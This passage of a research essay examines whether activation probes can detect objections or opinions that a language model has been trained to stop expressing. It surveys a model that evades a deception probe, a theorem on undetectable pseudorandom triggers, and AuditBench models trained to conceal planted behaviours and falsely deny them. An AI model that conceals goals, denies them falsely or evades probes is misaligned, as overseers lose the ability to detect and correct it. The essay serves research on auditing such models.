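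A second probe gives more reason for doubt. Haralambiev scored activations after the model had written its reasoning but before its answer, on a scale where deceptive examples average 0 and honest ones 1. The Liar averaged 0.25 and the Fanatic 10.05. A score that far above the honest examples probably means the activations lie outside the range where the probe works. When Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's reasoning with a handwritten version of the same argument, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged the model every time. If the Fanatic had come to represent hostility as protective, rewording the argument should not have changed the score so much. Haralambiev accepts that the evasion depends on the exact words the model writes, but still describes the model as having learned to believe.

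### Conflict probes and stance probes

Whatever the Fanatic believed, a conflict probe and a stance probe answer different questions. A conflict probe tests whether the model represents its current behaviour as wrong or dishonest, while a stance probe tests which position the model represents on a subject. For the advertising model, ideal versions of the two would give these readings:

| Later version of the advertising model | Conflict probe | Stance probe |
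|---|---|---|
| Objects, and represents its own compliance as wrong | Flags the reply | Objection |
| Objects, but represents compliance as right | No flag | Objection |
| Has come to approve of the advertisements | No flag | Approval |
| Has no view left | No flag | No more than in the control model |

The model in the second row is like a civil servant who disagrees with a policy but thinks it proper to carry it out. Developers train assistants to respect customers' decisions, so this may be a likely outcome of suppression, and a conflict probe would miss it. When a conflict probe detects nothing, the model may therefore still object, its view may have changed, or it may have no view at all. Haralambiev didn't fit a stance probe. A stance probe trained on arguments for and against the weight-loss industry might have found the Fanatic's position easily, particularly since the model wrote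 it out.

### What the hardness theorem proves

Haralambiev also offers a theorem that no efficient method can detect some kinds of misbehaviour. It uses a pseudorandom function F_k, whose outputs no efficient program can tell from random ones without the secret key k. According to the theorem, if a model misbehaves on input x exactly when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1, no efficient program can do noticeably better than guessing at predicting which new inputs will trigger the misbehaviour.

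The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a program could predict the triggers with accuracy ½ + δ, where δ is not negligibly small. We are given an unknown function G, which is either pseudorandom or truly random, and we simulate a model that misbehaves whenever the first bit of G(x) is 1. The program studies this model, and we then test the program on new inputs. Its accuracy will be about ½ + δ if G is pseudorandom, but only about ½ if G is truly random, because then nothing the program has seen helps with a new input. We could therefore use the accuracy to tell which kind of function G is, which should be impossible.

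The program in this proof has access only to the model's inputs and replies. Haralambiev extends the result to probes, arguing that computing an activation from an input is also efficient. But activations depend on the model's weights, and this model's weights must contain the key for it to work. The model also has to determine whether the trigger applies before it can misbehave, so its activations must contain the answer at some point. Haralambiev concedes in an appendix that covering a program with access to the model's internals would require a much stronger cryptographic tool, one that scrambles code so thoroughly that reading it gives no advantage. The paper leaves this step as a conjecture.

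No one has proved that real training produces such triggers, either. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to justify its behaviour pushes it towards them, but lists their actual complexity as an open question. In the experiment, the trigger was a question about weight, which could be detected with a short list of keywords. Requests for advertisements aimed at undecided voters are about as easy to recognise, so the theorem is no reason for the developer to expect a stance probe to fail.

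### Models with planted opinions

Researchers can get closer to the advertising case by planting an opinion, since they then know what they trained into the model. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. At least two of the behaviours resemble stances: scepticism about AI regulation when the conversation turns to specific legislation, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests.

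The researchers then trained the models not to confess. They collected prompts that made a model admit its behaviour, rewrote the admissions, and trained the model on the rewritten replies. But they also kept examples of the behaviour in the training data. The resulting models still criticise AI legislation and only avoid admitting that they tend to. By contrast, the advertising model's training removed the objection itself from its replies.

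An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, tried to work out what each model was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. When it could also steer the model with a direction for honesty, success fell to 22.3%, partly because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have. Another steering direction, derived from openings that draw out confessions, helped on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The best tool overall used no activations and instead generated many varied openings for the model to continue. With it, the investigator succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

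Reading activations helped much more with the opposition to AI regulation. On one version of the model, the investigator found the stance in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with sparse autoencoders and 14 with an activation oracle. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to describe activations in words. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator found the stance in 15 runs. But on the models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools that read or changed activations made the investigator slightly less successful on average. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't test a linear probe for any planted opinion. Their investigator also had to guess what to look for, which the advertising developer already knows.

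A model trained to hold an opinion may not actually hold it. Cooney surveyed seven families of models with planted beliefs and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. A model may have learned only to produce certain words in response to certain prompts. Cooney therefore tested new models on tasks outside their training. For example, a model trained to believe that its user is female should choose feminine forms when it translates the user's sentences into French. The models with a planted belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% of such tasks in one series and 78% in another. A model with a planted objection to political advertising should pass a similar test before anyone trains it not to express that objection.

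On Cooney's models, the two kinds of activation probe had balanced accuracies of 0.52 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 for guessing. Hollinsworth and colleagues later did much better on seven of the same planted behaviours and one of their own. Their probes had to distinguish a model's false denial of its planted goal from its true denial of a goal it didn't have, and reached an AUC of at least 0.90 on five of the eight models. Part of the improvement comes from the switch from balanced accuracy to AUC, since Cooney's probes had a median AUC of 0.75. Larger probes and more varied training data probably account for much of the rest. But using the probabilities the models gave to admitting or denying a lie worked about as well as using the probe, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908.

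The readings of these conflict probes depended on context. The eighth model promoted a fictional cloud company only when its instructions said the user was an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those users, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free-tier users, for whom training had kept the model close to its original behaviour. The model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that context. A developer looking for a silenced objection should therefore test the later version in the same settings where the early version objected.

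A probe may be unable to tell a belief successfully planted by training from one the model already held. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers planted false facts through training, and ordinary truth probes classified them as true. Even probes trained specifically to separate planted falsehoods from true facts missed the most plausible falsehoods. But the ordinary probes also classified false facts as true when they were only stated in the prompt, so a "true" classification doesn't show that training has lastingly changed what the model represents.

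Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, came closest to the missing experiment. They planted four of the AuditBench behaviours and trained the models to conceal them. They fitted truth probes on the unmodified model, then applied them without refitting before and after the concealment training. On Qwen3-14B, the frozen probe's AUC for telling real things from fictional ones was 0.84 in the unmodified model, fell to 0.65 after planting alone, and rose to 0.75 after concealment training. On Llama 3.3 70B, it stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. So a frozen probe can keep working through both stages, though not in every model. However, these probes tested whether the model represented invented companies and products as real. They did not test for the strong concern for animal welfare that was one of the planted behaviours.

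None of these studies plants a stance in a model, trains the model to stop expressing it, and then uses a frozen probe, steering and a control model. No other published experiment appears to do so either. The AuditBench models would be a good starting point because they are public. A researcher could take one that opposes AI regulation, confirm that it does so on unfamiliar tasks, and then train it to discuss legislation neutrally. An unmodified Llama given the same neutrality training would serve as the control.

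Planting a stance would also let the researcher check the weights directly. Glass and colleagues knew exactly what they had edited, so when refusals returned, they could tell that the edit was still almost entirely in place. The same measurement on a planted stance would show whether neutrality training had undone the planted change or left it in place and counteracted its effect. But Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning may leave traces that are unusually easy to detect. A probe that found a planted opinion after suppression might still miss one the model acquired gradually from ordinary training.
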